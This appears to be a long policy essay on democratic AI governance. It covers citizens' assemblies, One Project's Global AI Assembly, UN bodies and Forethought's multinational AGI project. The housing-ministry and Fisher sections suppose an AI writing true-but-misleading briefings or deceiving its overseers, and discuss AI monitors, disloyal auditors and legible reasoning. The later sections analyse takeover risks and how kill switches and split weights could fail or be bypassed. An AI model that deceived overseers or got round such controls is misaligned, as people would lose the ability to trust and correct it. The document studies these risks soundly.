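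Supporters of a global assembly also argue that it brings the people who would gain and the people who would lose into the same discussion, which local assemblies can't easily do. An assembly in Paris has no member from Bangladesh and little reason to give up anything for people there. Even if a thousand towns held excellent assemblies, whoever combined their recommendations and resolved the conflicts between them would have a great deal of power. John Dryzek, a political theorist who had earlier proposed a global assembly, adds in his foreword to the evaluation that it should be compared with existing alternatives, such as UN consultation, which he considers haphazard and largely inconsequential, and lobbying by campaign groups, most of them from rich countries. An elected world parliament might have a stronger claim to speak for humanity, but De Pryck, Chalaye and colleagues point to the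 obstacles to creating one.

The best division of work probably depends on who can carry out the decision. Residents of Nairobi don't need a world assembly to decide whether their schools should use an AI tutor, but a local assembly could not set limits for the foreign company that trains the model. On questions like the second, supporters of a global assembly seem right that local ones are not enough. Local assemblies could also each send a few members, chosen by lot, to a global one, whose members would then have already practised questioning experts and disagreeing with their neighbours. That would reduce the classroom problem of 2021, but a government that banned local assemblies would also keep its citizens out of the global one.

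## The proposal for a Global AI Assembly

The Global Assembly of 2021 could not make anyone act on its declaration. *How to Make AI Serve the Public*, a 2026 proposal from One Project, would create a Global AI Assembly (GAIA) with binding power over AI. One Project promotes economic democracy, and its founders include Justin Rosenstein, an early product leader at Facebook and Google.

### Goals, standards and enforcement

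Members of the public, chosen by lottery, would hear evidence and decide what AI should be for, which risks are unacceptable and how to share the wealth it creates. A technical body of experts would turn those decisions into standards and answer to the assemblies. Existing governments and institutions would do most of the enforcing. States that control the supply of advanced chips could withhold them, regulators could apply laws such as the EU's AI Act, and public bodies could influence AI companies as shareholders. One Project also mentions lawsuits, local agreements and taxes on automation.

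Suppose an assembly draws a red line that no AI may cut off a household's income unless an official can explain why. The technical body would have to define "income" and "explanation". Chip controls would be of little use against a housing ministry that broke the rule, because it could run its system on chips it already had. A court that could order the ministry to restore the payment would work much better. Chip controls are better suited to rules about training the most powerful models, because that requires enormous numbers of new chips.

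One Project wants the public to hold a "governing share" of every large AI company. This could include a golden share, which lets its holder veto certain decisions. It thinks the most likely opportunity would be a crisis in which a company needed a bailout. It wants shares as well as rules because of what happened to American radio. Congress made broadcasters trustees of the public airwaves in return for their licences, but over the following decades industry lobbying removed every meaningful obligation.

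GAIA would let local people decide local matters, such as whether to build a data centre in their town. One Project cites a poll in which 66% of Americans supported citizen panels "helping set AI rules". That is encouraging, but people who want a panel to help their own government may not want a world assembly to bind it.

### Ireland's assemblies and the voters

One Project credits Ireland's assemblies with breaking decades of deadlock over same-sex marriage and abortion. *Citizens' Assemblies for Referendums and Constitutional Reforms* reports four Irish assemblies in a row and three successful referendums, a record no other country has matched. But none could change the constitution itself. The government had to agree to hold a referendum, and the voters then decided.

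The first assembly, the Convention on the Constitution (2012–2014), included 33 politicians alongside 66 citizens and a chair, according to a March 2017 information note from its successor, the Citizens' Assembly. Including them may have helped the Convention's recommendations in parliament, but it makes the Convention a poor precedent for an assembly of ordinary people acting alone.

| Subject | Members in favour | What the government did | Result |
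|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage | 79% | Held a referendum | Passed in 2015 |
| Lower minimum age for presidents | 50% (47% against) | Held a referendum | Defeated in 2015 |
| Stronger economic and social rights | 85% | Rejected the idea | No referendum |
| Abortion without restriction | 64% | Held a referendum and promised a law | Passed in 2018 with 66% |

The third row matters most for GAIA, because the Convention's members supported economic and social rights by a larger majority than same-sex marriage, and the government still refused. The overall record was better. *What happens after a citizens assembly* (politicalreform.ie, 2018), by the Convention's former research director David Farrell, reports at least some progress on eight of the Convention's ten subjects by July 2018, although "progress" includes a lost referendum and several that the government had only promised. A sceptical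 comment published with the article suggests that the assemblies merely gave the government cover for referendums that a junior coalition partner wanted. Doyle and Walsh, in *Deliberation in constitutional amendment*, also stress that success requires the support of the majority in parliament.

In 2024 voters rejected two further amendments that had followed an assembly, with 67% and 73% voting no. Glennon (2024) points out in *The future for citizens' assemblies in Ireland* that the government had weakened one of them. The assembly wanted to oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care in the home and the wider community, but the government's version said only that the state would "strive" to support care within families. Glennon argues that the abortion referendum succeeded because most people already wanted change, the assembly had produced a detailed plan, and parliament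 had a clear procedure for dealing with it.

GAIA would rarely have all three advantages. Even if a limit on AI had wide support, the governments that had to enforce it might be the ones it was meant to restrain. GAIA also could not bypass those governments by calling a referendum, because there is no world electorate.

### Were the French recommendations binding?

One Project wrongly says that the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate "produced binding climate recommendations". Between October 2019 and June 2020, 150 people chosen by lottery drew up 149 proposals for cutting France's emissions. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass these on "unfiltered", but the prime minister's letter to the organisers committed the government only to a public response. The constitution lets only parliament make laws. According to Verfassungsblog's *Lessons from the French Citizens' Climate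 Convention* (2021), the convention's role was therefore advisory, despite what the president's speeches suggested.

Macron rejected three proposals outright: a tax on dividends, a speed limit of 110 km/h and a change to the preamble of the constitution. A junior minister then told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that he had taken up all the others without a filter, and an opposition deputy called out that this was false. Parliament passed a climate law in July 2021 that left out or weakened many of the proposals. That month the government also abandoned a promised referendum to put the environment into Article 1 of the constitution, after senators objected to the word "guarantees".

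The convention still achieved more than its reputation suggests. Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025), in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*, found that the government had implemented 20% of the recommendations unchanged and another 51% in modified form. Of the 149 recommendations, that would be about 30 unchanged and 76 modified, with 43 not implemented. The convention also brought some proposals into the political debate for the first time.

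The French government preferred recommendations that offered incentives over those that imposed regulation, and it responded more to detailed recommendations. Both findings are a problem for GAIA. A red line is a regulation, the type of recommendation the government was least willing to adopt, and an assembly that leaves the details to experts will tend to produce general recommendations.

The convention also suggests how GAIA's technical body might work. Lawyers wrote 95 legal texts based on the members' proposals. Fifteen votes against a text were enough to reject it, and members rejected five. Those who worked on housing complained that experts had added fines and penalties the group had not discussed, and got the draft changed. GAIA's assemblies would need a similar right to see and reject the finished standards.

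If the recommendations had been binding, the convention's members could have imposed rules that they feared most people would reject. They voted against putting most of the recommendations to a referendum for that reason. After nine months of study, they may have known better than the public, but they were also no longer typical of it. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who studied the convention, sees more danger in purely advisory assemblies. In DemNext's *Politics Without Politicians*, she says that they will be too weak, easy to capture and liable to create an illusion of power. A compromise would be to let an assembly's rule take effect unless parliament votes it down in public by a fixed date.

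### Forty people in French-speaking Switzerland

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent four days discussing AI. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the centre, part of a technical university in Lausanne, wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people. Of these, 734 filled in a questionnaire, 177 volunteered, and the organisers selected 40 by weighted lottery.

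The members made 20 proposals, by the organisers' count. They wanted a federal AI office, a levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, and an independent body to audit AI systems. They also asked for limits on AI's power to make decisions on its own, under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master".

These are sensible judgements about what people value, and people can make them without understanding neural networks. They are much less useful as standards, because none of them includes a figure or a deadline. The members said the new office should respect "Swiss values", but didn't say what it should do when neutrality and economic interest conflict. The levy would require somebody to prove that a job disappeared because of AI, and the members didn't say how. They drafted and approved all 20 proposals on the last day, so more time would probably have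 helped.

The organiser's influence is harder to assess. Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, was the main expert on the first day and spoke again on the second. Two members of parliament and a speaker from another organisation also took part. At the end, members reported a more favourable view of AI than before. One of their proposals was for lasting public funding of AI research, with EPFL as its first example.

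None of this shows that the organisers manipulated anyone. People may well become less afraid of a technology once they understand it, and EPFL is an obvious candidate for research money. Members rated the centre's neutrality at 9.8 on an 11-point scale, which measures how much they trusted it. They had heard too few competing accounts to judge whether its briefing left anything out.

The survey is also awkward for the idea of a world assembly. When the organisers asked who should be mainly responsible for governing AI, 31% of respondents named the Swiss government and only 7% named international organisations.

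### Four tasks

In the August 2026 essay *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue separates four tasks that people often lump together as AI governance.

Assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept for it, but not to finding out why a system has failed. That takes speed and specialist knowledge, and may involve information that is dangerous to share. Assemblies are also too slow to choose an emergency response, but they can decide in advance what officials may do in an emergency and review afterwards whether the officials stayed within those limits.

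This division seems right, and it fits the Swiss experience. But it means the assembly's members must rely on someone else's diagnosis of a failure when they judge whether the officials acted properly.

### An assembly over one governing AI

The housing ministry that receives 2,000 applications a day can serve as a test. An assembly of 60 residents, drawn by lot, could oversee its AI system for a year. The assembly would set limits, receive audits, review past decisions and have the power to get the system suspended.

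The assembly's first job is to set the limits. The members might decide that the system must treat city and village applicants fairly. If 200 of 1,000 city applicants and 100 of 1,000 village applicants earned too much to qualify, a system that made no mistakes would refuse 20% of the city applicants and 10% of the villagers. It would fail a test that required equal refusal rates but pass one that required equal error rates. If the members only write "fairly", the ministry's engineers will choose the test. The members should therefore vote on worked examples like this one, then on the finished rule.

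Every month an independent auditor checks 300 randomly chosen decisions and reports to the assembly. A fault that affects one decision in 200 harms ten households a day, yet the sample has a 22% chance of containing no cases (0.995^300 ≈ 0.22). With a sample of 1,000, that chance falls below 1%. The auditor must also draw the sample from the complete record, because if the ministry supplies the files, a larger sample may only make a false result look more certain.

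To review past decisions, the members could read 30 files in two full days, at half an hour each. Each file contains the system's own explanation of its decision, which may be plausible but have little to do with what produced the result. People who gave up halfway through the application have no file. The assembly should therefore hear some applicants in person and pick part of its cases from complaints. It also needs the power to reopen cases, so that its review can help the families whose files it reads.

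The members can't meet overnight to stop a faulty system, so they decide in advance when it must be suspended. If the auditor's checks show that more than 2% of a week's refusals were wrong, an officer outside the ministry must switch the system off. The ministry could avoid this by relabelling doubtful refusals as "incomplete applications", which would not count. Suspension would also leave people to do the system's work. At half an hour per application, 2,000 applications a day would take 1,000 hours, or about 143 caseworkers. If the ministry had already dismissed them, suspension would hurt the households it was supposed to protect, and the officer would be reluctant to order it. A narrower rule would let the system keep granting allowances but hold every refusal until a person had looked at it.

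### When the ministry prepares the briefing

All four powers are of little use if the members misunderstand what the system does. The ministry has the data and the staff, so it will probably offer to prepare the briefing, and it may have its AI write the first draft.

That draft could state that 99.5% of last year's 500,000 decisions were correct. The other 2,500 were wrong, and if they all concerned the 10,000 applicants with irregular incomes, the system was wrong about one in four of those applicants. A member who sees only the first figure will probably leave the system alone, but will want to know what is going wrong after seeing the second. Checking the briefing's facts would not expose the problem, because every statement in it is true.

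It would be worse if the AI were misleading the members deliberately, whether on the minister's orders or because of a fault in its training. Members might ask the same system follow-up questions and get patient, detailed and misleading answers. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, spoke of "growing evidence of deceptive AI behaviour" when the United Nations (2026) released the panel's first report.

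Lay members can reject expert advice. In France, they refused to recommend a national carbon tax, although most of the experts who addressed them favoured one. But they knew from their own lives what a fuel tax would cost, whereas few members of a housing assembly would have experienced an error that affects one applicant in 200. It would help if the ministry and a tenants' organisation each wrote a briefing from the same records. Members should also be able to call witnesses the ministry has not suggested. A tenants' organisation with three employees could not read 500,000 decisions, though, so it would need its own AI.

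### An AI as strong as the executive's

Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, argues that all overseers of a government will need AI of their own. In the United States, he expects the executive branch to automate first and Congress and the courts to fall behind. He proposes giving every member of Congress AI as strong as the executive's best, and giving Congress as a whole as much computing power as the executive has.

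Congress's AI agents could then read every input and output of the executive's agents, along with the reasoning those agents write down as they work. If they found unconstitutional conduct, Congress could suspend payments for the executive's computing power. Fisher wants Congress to be able to do this quickly because AI works so fast that a month's delay could allow years' worth of damage to democracy.

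Because an overseer's AI might be disloyal, Fisher proposes that several independent organisations build AIs that audit one another, so that a hidden fault in one does not ruin the whole system. He also proposes a "trust relay", in which people would vet the first powerful AIs by ordinary means while humans still build them, and those AIs would help vet the next generation. The relay has to start before AI development is fully automated, because afterwards nobody could be sure that the first AIs in it were trustworthy.

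If the ministry is honest, the overseer's AI probably does not have to be as strong as the system it reviews. A modest system with the complete records could have found the problem with irregular incomes by sorting errors by type of applicant. Strength matters more if the system under review is trying to hide something, since a weaker AI might miss a pattern that a stronger one had disguised. Even equal strength may not be enough then, because the side that is hiding something knows where to hide it. Access to records is therefore the more urgent and cheaper half of Fisher's proposal.

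Several AIs could still share a blind spot if their makers trained them on similar data. Reading an agent's written reasoning helps only if that reasoning reflects what the agent is really doing. A Congress that could cut off the executive's computing power at any moment could use the threat to get its way on unrelated matters, so a court should be able to reverse the decision quickly.

Members of Congress have staff and years in office to learn how far they can trust their tools, but an assembly member drawn by lot might have only a few weekends. A permanent office would have to run the assembly's AI, and members would depend on that office as they had previously depended on the ministry, though they could at least compare the two accounts. The office should report any disagreement between the AIs and include the original cases for members to examine.

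### What the United Nations already has

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies that somewhat resemble parts of GAIA. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts from every region, who serve independently of governments and companies. It released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and will publish its first full report in 2027. The panel warned that policymakers need evidence to govern AI well, but may miss their chance to act if they wait until it is conclusive. This is a good argument for setting limits in advance, but the panel's job is to inform governments, and it cannot set those limits itself.

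The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It is meant to discuss cooperation and "share best practices and lessons learned", according to CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, but Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports 2,200 participants from over 100 countries. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

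Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, consider the Dialogue a rare opportunity at a time when countries have ever fewer places to cooperate. But people from campaign groups and companies who met in Geneva straight afterwards wanted to know more about how the organisers shape its agenda, and asked that the people AI affects have more than a symbolic role. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* likewise calls for meaningful participation by historically underrepresented groups.

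A group of researchers and campaigners has proposed a Citizens' Track. Their paper, summarised in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026), asks the leaders of international AI bodies to create "docking points", formal entry points where they would hear, consider and engage with the results of public deliberations around the world. The group had already put its case in writing to the chairs of the UN's Global Dialogue, as *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) explains. It also published a collection of more than 80 cases of public participation in AI, with over 200,000 participants in more than 95 countries, according to *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (University of Sheffield, 2026).

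Docking points address a weakness of many early experiments, which Tech Policy Press' *Toward representative AI governance* describes as "nice to have" and easy to keep apart from the real decisions. But a duty to "engage" with a recommendation does not require adopting it, or even explaining a refusal. The Citizens' Track also had no dedicated budget in the weeks after its launch, according to Connected by Data (2026), one of the organisations behind it.

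The group hopes that hundreds of community assemblies will contribute to the next Dialogue. If 300 of them each sent 20 proposals, as many as the Swiss assembly made, delegates would have 6,000 to consider, and the 2026 meeting lasted two days. A person or an AI would have to summarise the proposals, and would largely determine what the delegates heard. The assemblies could reduce this danger by choosing a few of their members to check the summary before it went to the delegates.

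### China, speed and secrecy

GAIA would go much further than the Citizens' Track, so it faces harder objections, including that China might ignore it. One Project replies that GAIA only needs cooperation among the democracies that control the chip supply chain, and that these countries already coordinate their export controls. It compares GAIA to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which did not need the Soviet Union to agree on every point.

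The comparison with the IAEA has two weaknesses. The Soviet Union was a founding member of the agency and had a seat on its board. In addition, member states govern the agency, so it is a precedent for an international technical body but not for one under the authority of people chosen by lottery.

The enforcing states might also have doubts. The United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands are central to the production of advanced chips. But they have only about 7% of the world's people, so they would have about seven seats in an assembly of 100. Their parliaments would have to enforce rules that people from other countries had mostly written, perhaps at a cost to their own companies.

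Fisher fears that a country that only regulates and slows down AI will lose the race to China. One Project answers that everyone loses an uncoordinated race. Who is right depends partly on which rule is being considered. Democracies would give China little or no advantage by requiring an official to explain every refusal of a benefit, but they could lose a great deal if they stopped training more powerful models and China carried on. GAIA could reasonably start with rules of the first kind, though these would do little to stop a company or a state from using a very powerful model to take control.

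One Project says that an assembly can produce policy in weeks, faster than most legislatures. Deliberation can be that quick, since the Swiss assembly needed only four days, but acting on the results has taken longer elsewhere. Eleven months passed between the Irish abortion assembly's report and the referendum, and more than a year between the French convention's last session and the climate law. GAIA would also have to wait for its technical body to write a standard and for several states to adopt it. Xiyue's division of tasks partly addresses this delay, because officials can act at once within limits that an assembly has already set, but it only works for dangers the assembly has foreseen.

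Secrecy is the hardest of the three for an assembly. One Project argues that members need not approve classified operations, just as the US Congress does not approve individual military missions. But some members of Congress receive secret briefings and can question the people in charge. A farmer chosen by lottery in one country would not get access to another country's military secrets. If GAIA banned AI systems loyal to a single leader, its inspectors would most need to check the armed forces, where states could most easily keep them out. States could allow vetted inspectors from several countries to examine military AI systems and report publicly only whether the systems had broken the rule, but the assembly would have to trust that report without seeing the evidence.

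### Who would check GAIA?

One Project wants a single organisation to convene the assemblies, write the standards, hold the public's shares in AI companies and manage how AI's wealth is shared. This would put a great deal of power in one place. One Project argues that members chosen by lottery would be harder to capture than politicians because they have no donors to please. A lottery would remove the influence of campaign donations, but a company could still offer a member a job after the assembly, and a government could threaten a member's family.

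The permanent staff would be a more attractive target. Assembly members would leave after a few months, while the staff would stay for years, choose the experts and remember what the last assembly had decided. At Ireland's Convention on the Constitution, a support team drafted the ballot papers on Saturday night. Members discussed the wording on Sunday morning and usually approved it by voice vote, with little time for changes. GAIA's staff could have this kind of influence over every question for years, rather than over one question for a weekend.

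Public ownership would create another conflict of interest. If GAIA's shares paid for child care and pensions, a strict safety rule that cut an AI company's profits would also cut funding for those programs. Assembly members might then hesitate to adopt the rule, even if nobody had tried to influence them.

Separating the functions would reduce these dangers. One body could draw the lots, another could write the standards and a third could hold the shares, and a court could hear complaints against all three. A new assembly could review each organisation after five years and dismiss its leaders. The lottery could also choose some members of the committee that selects the experts, so that the staff would not have sole control of the committee.

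Governments would have to write a treaty to give GAIA these powers. GAIA could then restrain them, so they would probably want a veto, or at least votes of their own.

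## A multinational AI project with weighted votes

In January 2026 the research group Forethought published *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a plan for governments to build the most powerful AI together and vote on what to do with it. The paper includes a draft treaty in plain English. Its author calls the plan tentative and is sure that many of the details are wrong. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), Forethought's introduction to this and related papers, says the group doesn't currently intend to take the work further. But the plan gives exact percentages, so anybody can work out who would win a vote.

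### Nine founders and a ban on rivals

The project would first build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Forethought defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. It would then build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share secret intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making chips. Taiwan is essential too, but Forethought leaves it out to make it easier for China to join later. Other countries could join, as could companies worth more than $1 trillion.

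Members would need the project's permission to train any model with more than 10^27 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer does during training. They would also have to let the project verify that the model could not do much to automate AI research. The project would hire one or more existing companies to develop its own models, and might pay for training runs three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt.

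A country that stayed outside but kept to the limit would be "in good standing". It would get a share of the profits, access to some of the models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that broke the limit would lose all trade related to AI.

Forethought wants a monopoly mainly to gain time. A developer with no close rival could stop for a few months at the most dangerous point, whereas one only a few weeks ahead might not dare. Forethought wants several countries in charge so that none controls superintelligence alone. To be acceptable to Washington, the plan would give the other members influence over only a few major decisions and leave the rest to the United States. The other members would also share the cost and guarantee the United States a supply of chips. If it refused to join, they could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines or sell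 them to China. Forethought admits that such threats are far outside today's politics, but expects governments to act differently if they believe AGI is close.

### How Intelsat shared its votes

The plan is nicknamed "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat's original list of prospective members in 1964 had eighteen countries and the Vatican, each with votes in proportion to its share of the costs. According to the treaty text in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), the United States started with 61.0%. Countries that joined later could take no more than 17% between them, and the original members' shares shrank in proportion, so the American share could not fall below about 50.6% (61.0 × 0.83).

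The United States still could not make every decision alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets and the choice of satellites, needed the votes of the largest member plus another 12.5 percentage points. For some of these, the additional votes required fell to 8.5 points if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. Britain had 8.4%, slightly too little to provide the additional votes alone.

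A permanent agreement replaced these rules in 1973. It capped any one governor at 40% of the votes and shared any excess equally among the others (text hosted by the Aerospace Corporation, 2021).

| Date | US share | What an important decision needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 61.0% of votes | The US votes plus 12.5 points |
| From 1973 | At most 40% of votes | Two-thirds of votes, from at least four governors; or all governors but three, whatever their votes |
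| March 1994 | 20.2% of investment | The same |

The last figure comes from COMSAT's *Form 10-K* (1994), the annual report of the private company that represented the United States. The US share fell so far because Intelsat adjusted each member's share every year to match its use of the satellites. At 20.2%, the United States still had the largest share of the 131 members.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) treats Intelsat as proof that countries can build a strategically important technology together. The negotiations took only two years, and the network covered the world by 1969. Members made most decisions unanimously, but when they disagreed, the United States had some advantages beyond its voting share. Pelton (2025), in *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry*, recalls a dispute over an extra satellite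 that NASA wanted for its astronaut programme. The Swiss representative objected that it would delay a bigger satellite that many European countries needed, but Intelsat's committee agreed to build NASA's first. The committee's chairman was a vice president of COMSAT, the contractor that managed the satellites under the committee's supervision.

The comparison is weakest on how bargaining power changes over time. In 1964 the United States was the only member that could launch satellites, and it expected others to catch up. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964) advised using American bargaining power that "may well be at its peak during the early years". A country that expects to get weaker has a reason to trade future votes for a quick agreement. With AGI, the country that controls the project might expect to get much stronger. Forethought's draft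 treaty is also temporary, but it allows up to five years after AGI arrives to reach a permanent agreement. By then the allies might have nothing to bargain with, because the project would no longer need their chips or researchers.

A satellite network also couldn't overthrow a government. Armed forces built separate satellites for secret work, but a general AI used to plan school timetables could plan a cyberattack just as easily.

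### Counting the votes

Forethought divides the project's shares, and therefore its votes, as follows.

- The United States has 52%.
- The other eight founders have 15% between them, or just under 2% each on average.
- Countries in good standing have 10%. Half of this goes equally to each country and half goes by population.
- The remaining 23% is for sale to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries get votes.

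Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, can settle them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds, including which company to hire, limits on the rules that the AI must follow, and when to release a model. The United States can block any of these because the other members have only 48% combined, but it needs at least 14.7 points from them to pass one. The nine founders together have 67%, a third of a point more than required. If no other member voted with them, a founding ally with 2% could block a decision by withholding its vote.

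But this assumes that every share carries a vote. If companies bought the whole 23% and the project excluded their non-voting shares from the count, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the vote. It could then pass every major decision alone. Forethought does not specify whether non-voting shares count toward the total.

It is also unclear whether the 10% for countries in good standing would carry votes for those that had not joined. The draft lists influence over decisions as something members get in addition to what these countries receive, which suggests that the 10% would not carry votes.

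| Shares that count | US | All nine founders | Can the US reach two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 52.0% | 67.0% | No |
| All but the reserved 10% | 57.8% | 74.4% | No |
| All but the 23% for sale | 67.5% | 87.0% | Yes |
| Only the founders' | 77.6% | 100% | Yes |

The United States reaches two-thirds of the vote once 22 points have dropped out. If the reserved shares carry votes, companies would have to buy almost everything on offer for this to happen, and one country could prevent it by buying 2%. If the reserved shares carry no votes, companies need to buy only 12 of the 23 points. That is quite possible, because Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and a few of the richest companies could raise 23% of that, or $230 billion, more easily than most governments.

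The problem could even arise on the first day. Forethought wants to sell the 23% in stages, so most of it would have no owner at first. If unsold shares don't count, the United States would start with at least 67.5%.

The plan's main text would prevent this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine) to agree to any major decision, so any four allies could block one. But the draft treaty omits this condition and requires only two-thirds of the votes. Under the draft, 67.5% would be enough to amend the treaty itself, and the United States could then remove any remaining limits.

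The founders could fix this by adding the missing condition to the treaty or by copying the 1964 rule, which required the largest member's votes plus 12.5 percentage points. That threshold cannot fail in the same way, because it rises with the largest member's share. If the United States held 67.5% of the votes, it would need 80% to pass a decision.

Two other gaps would remain. The draft has no rule for who decides whether a question is major, and if that choice counts as an ordinary matter, the United States would make it. At Intelsat after 1973, the chairman decided whether a question was one of substance or of procedure, but two-thirds of the governors present could overrule him, with one vote each. Also, the draft's list of major decisions includes deploying a model but doesn't mention using one inside the project. A government might get most of what it wanted from a powerful AI before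 anyone deployed it, for instance by having it search for weaknesses in foreign computer networks.

The other gap is enforcement, which Forethought's draft also lists as a major decision. If the United States broke the agreement, the other members would need two-thirds of the votes to act against it but could have at most 48%, so they would have to rely on something other than voting. Intelsat's later rule would have let them overrule the United States, because a decision could pass if all but three governors supported it, regardless of their voting shares.

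### Data centres, switches and split weights

Forethought therefore adds physical checks to stop the United States from taking over the project once the project has built AGI. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Leaders of all the founding members would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. The project would encrypt each model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and divide them so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. The draft treaty includes only the first of these checks, the split of computing power.

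The data centres are the easiest of these checks to understand and probably the weakest. Half of them are in the United States, and an American president could send soldiers to seize them. Half the chips might be too few to train the next model on schedule, but they could run many copies of an existing one. The allies would be in a stronger position if the government that seized the American half had no working model to run there.

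**The switches** let a leader stop a system that otherwise keeps running, so they put people on the loop. Forethought does not specify how many leaders must act together. If one is enough, a single ally can stop a takeover, but a hacker who has broken into one prime minister's office, or a leader who wants a bigger share of the profits, can also shut the system down. Suppose each of the nine has a 1% chance per year of triggering a switch by mistake or out of malice. The chance that at least one does so is almost 9% a year (1 − 0.99^9). Requiring any three to act together would reduce the yearly chance of a wrongful shutdown to less than 0.01%, as long as the failures were independent, but three allies would then have to agree, perhaps within an hour, to defy the United States.

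A government that controls the building can also cut the cable to the switch. Engineers could design the data centre to stop unless it regularly received a fresh signal from the allies. Cutting the cable would then shut it down, but so would a storm that damaged the cable. If hospitals and power grids depended on the AI, leaders would also hesitate to turn it off, just as an officer would hesitate to suspend the housing ministry's system after the caseworkers had gone.

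The plan's author doubts that the United States would accept the switches. *An international project to develop AGI*, another edition of Forethought's plan, describes a milder version in a footnote, in which each founder owns a fixed part of the chips and can destroy only that part. This removes most of the opportunity for blackmail but also much of the protection, because the United States would keep its own chips whatever the others did.

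**The split weights** keep people in the loop, since the model can't run until enough founders agree. Forethought suggests a method called Shamir's Secret Sharing. For example, to share the secret number 7 among three people, the founders could choose a line that starts at height 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and give each person one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and see where it starts. One person alone learns nothing, because a line from any starting height could pass through their point. Requiring six people out of nine would take a curve that needs six points to determine it. Real systems do the arithmetic in a way that also hides clues about the size of the number. The founders would probably split the key to the encrypted model this way, because a key is much smaller than the model.

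The mathematics is sound, but it protects a model only while it is locked. Whoever trains the model has the weights before anyone splits them. The project must also unlock the model to run it, and then somebody in the data centre may be able to copy it. Special chips can keep a model encrypted while it is in use, but then everyone has to trust the company that makes the chips. A government with enough computing power and the right engineers could also train a similar model.

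Five of the nine founders already share intelligence with one another, so if they acted together, they would need only one more to unlock the weights. Six allies could also unlock a model without the United States, which Washington would be unlikely to accept. Any four founders could block access for everyone, and if four lost their parts of the key in a cyberattack, the encrypted model would be permanently unusable.

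These checks seem most useful against a slow or hesitant takeover. A president who had to seize foreign data centres, cut cables and steal a key would need many willing helpers, at least until AI could do their work. The founders should test the switches and locks before the ban on rival projects takes effect, because the allies would have little to fall back on if a switch or lock failed after that.

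### The alternatives

Forethought compares its plan with three others. The closest is **a project run by the United States alone**, which would be quicker to set up, have less bureaucracy and might have fewer people who could leak its secrets. But no foreign government would have a vote if a president used the project to stay in power. Forethought's plan would protect against this better if its checks worked. If they failed, the result would be much the same as with an American project, except that the allies would have helped pay for it and promised not to build their own.

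**Private companies under regulation** would have more freedom to try different ideas, and no single organisation would control all the strongest models. Forethought fears that they would race one another, neglect safety, and have security too weak to keep out foreign spies. It also doubts that development would stay private. Its *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that a government would probably intervene once a company was about to build AGI, and might then hastily set up a project without allies. In that case, the choice would be between a project run by one country and one run by several. But this is not inevitable, because a government that could take over a company could regulate it instead.

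**A project led by the United Nations** would represent far more people and be more likely to include China. Forethought considers it less feasible because the United States would have to give up much more power. It would also give authoritarian governments more influence, and a veto in the Security Council could paralyse it.

The comparison leaves out the possibility of not building superintelligence at all. *Summary* (2026) describes a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risk of human extinction from AI. Countries that signed it could neither develop superintelligence nor let anyone within their jurisdiction work towards it. Unlike the other arrangements, a ban would leave no superintelligence for anyone to seize, but it would be hard to maintain. Signatories would not have to enforce the ban on other countries, although they would have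 to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so. Both treaties require governments to detect secret training runs, so work on detection would be useful under either.

### Would a monopoly create the danger?

The most awkward criticism of the plan comes from Forethought itself. Its *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (December 2024) concluded, with great uncertainty, that combining Western projects into one would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

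Competitors have the skill to notice when a rival's model is dangerous or secretly loyal to somebody, and a reason to publicise it. If there is only one project, most of the people who could find a hidden loyalty work for it. Competitors also sell their best systems to win customers, whereas a monopoly can keep its best system to itself, leaving customers without an equally strong AI to check what the monopoly is doing. A single project would probably also work more closely with the US government, because the president can pay more attention to one project than to five.

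A well-designed project could reduce these dangers by letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and by publishing its risk assessments. But a monopoly would sell good products because of a policy that its governors can change, whereas a company in a competitive market has to sell them to survive. In a 2024 analysis, Forethought asked what would stop a central project from ignoring its checks "once it has huge amounts of power". The 2026 plan relies on votes, switches and split weights to prevent this. These safeguards are more concrete than most, but each depends on allies being willing and able to resist the United States when it is strongest.

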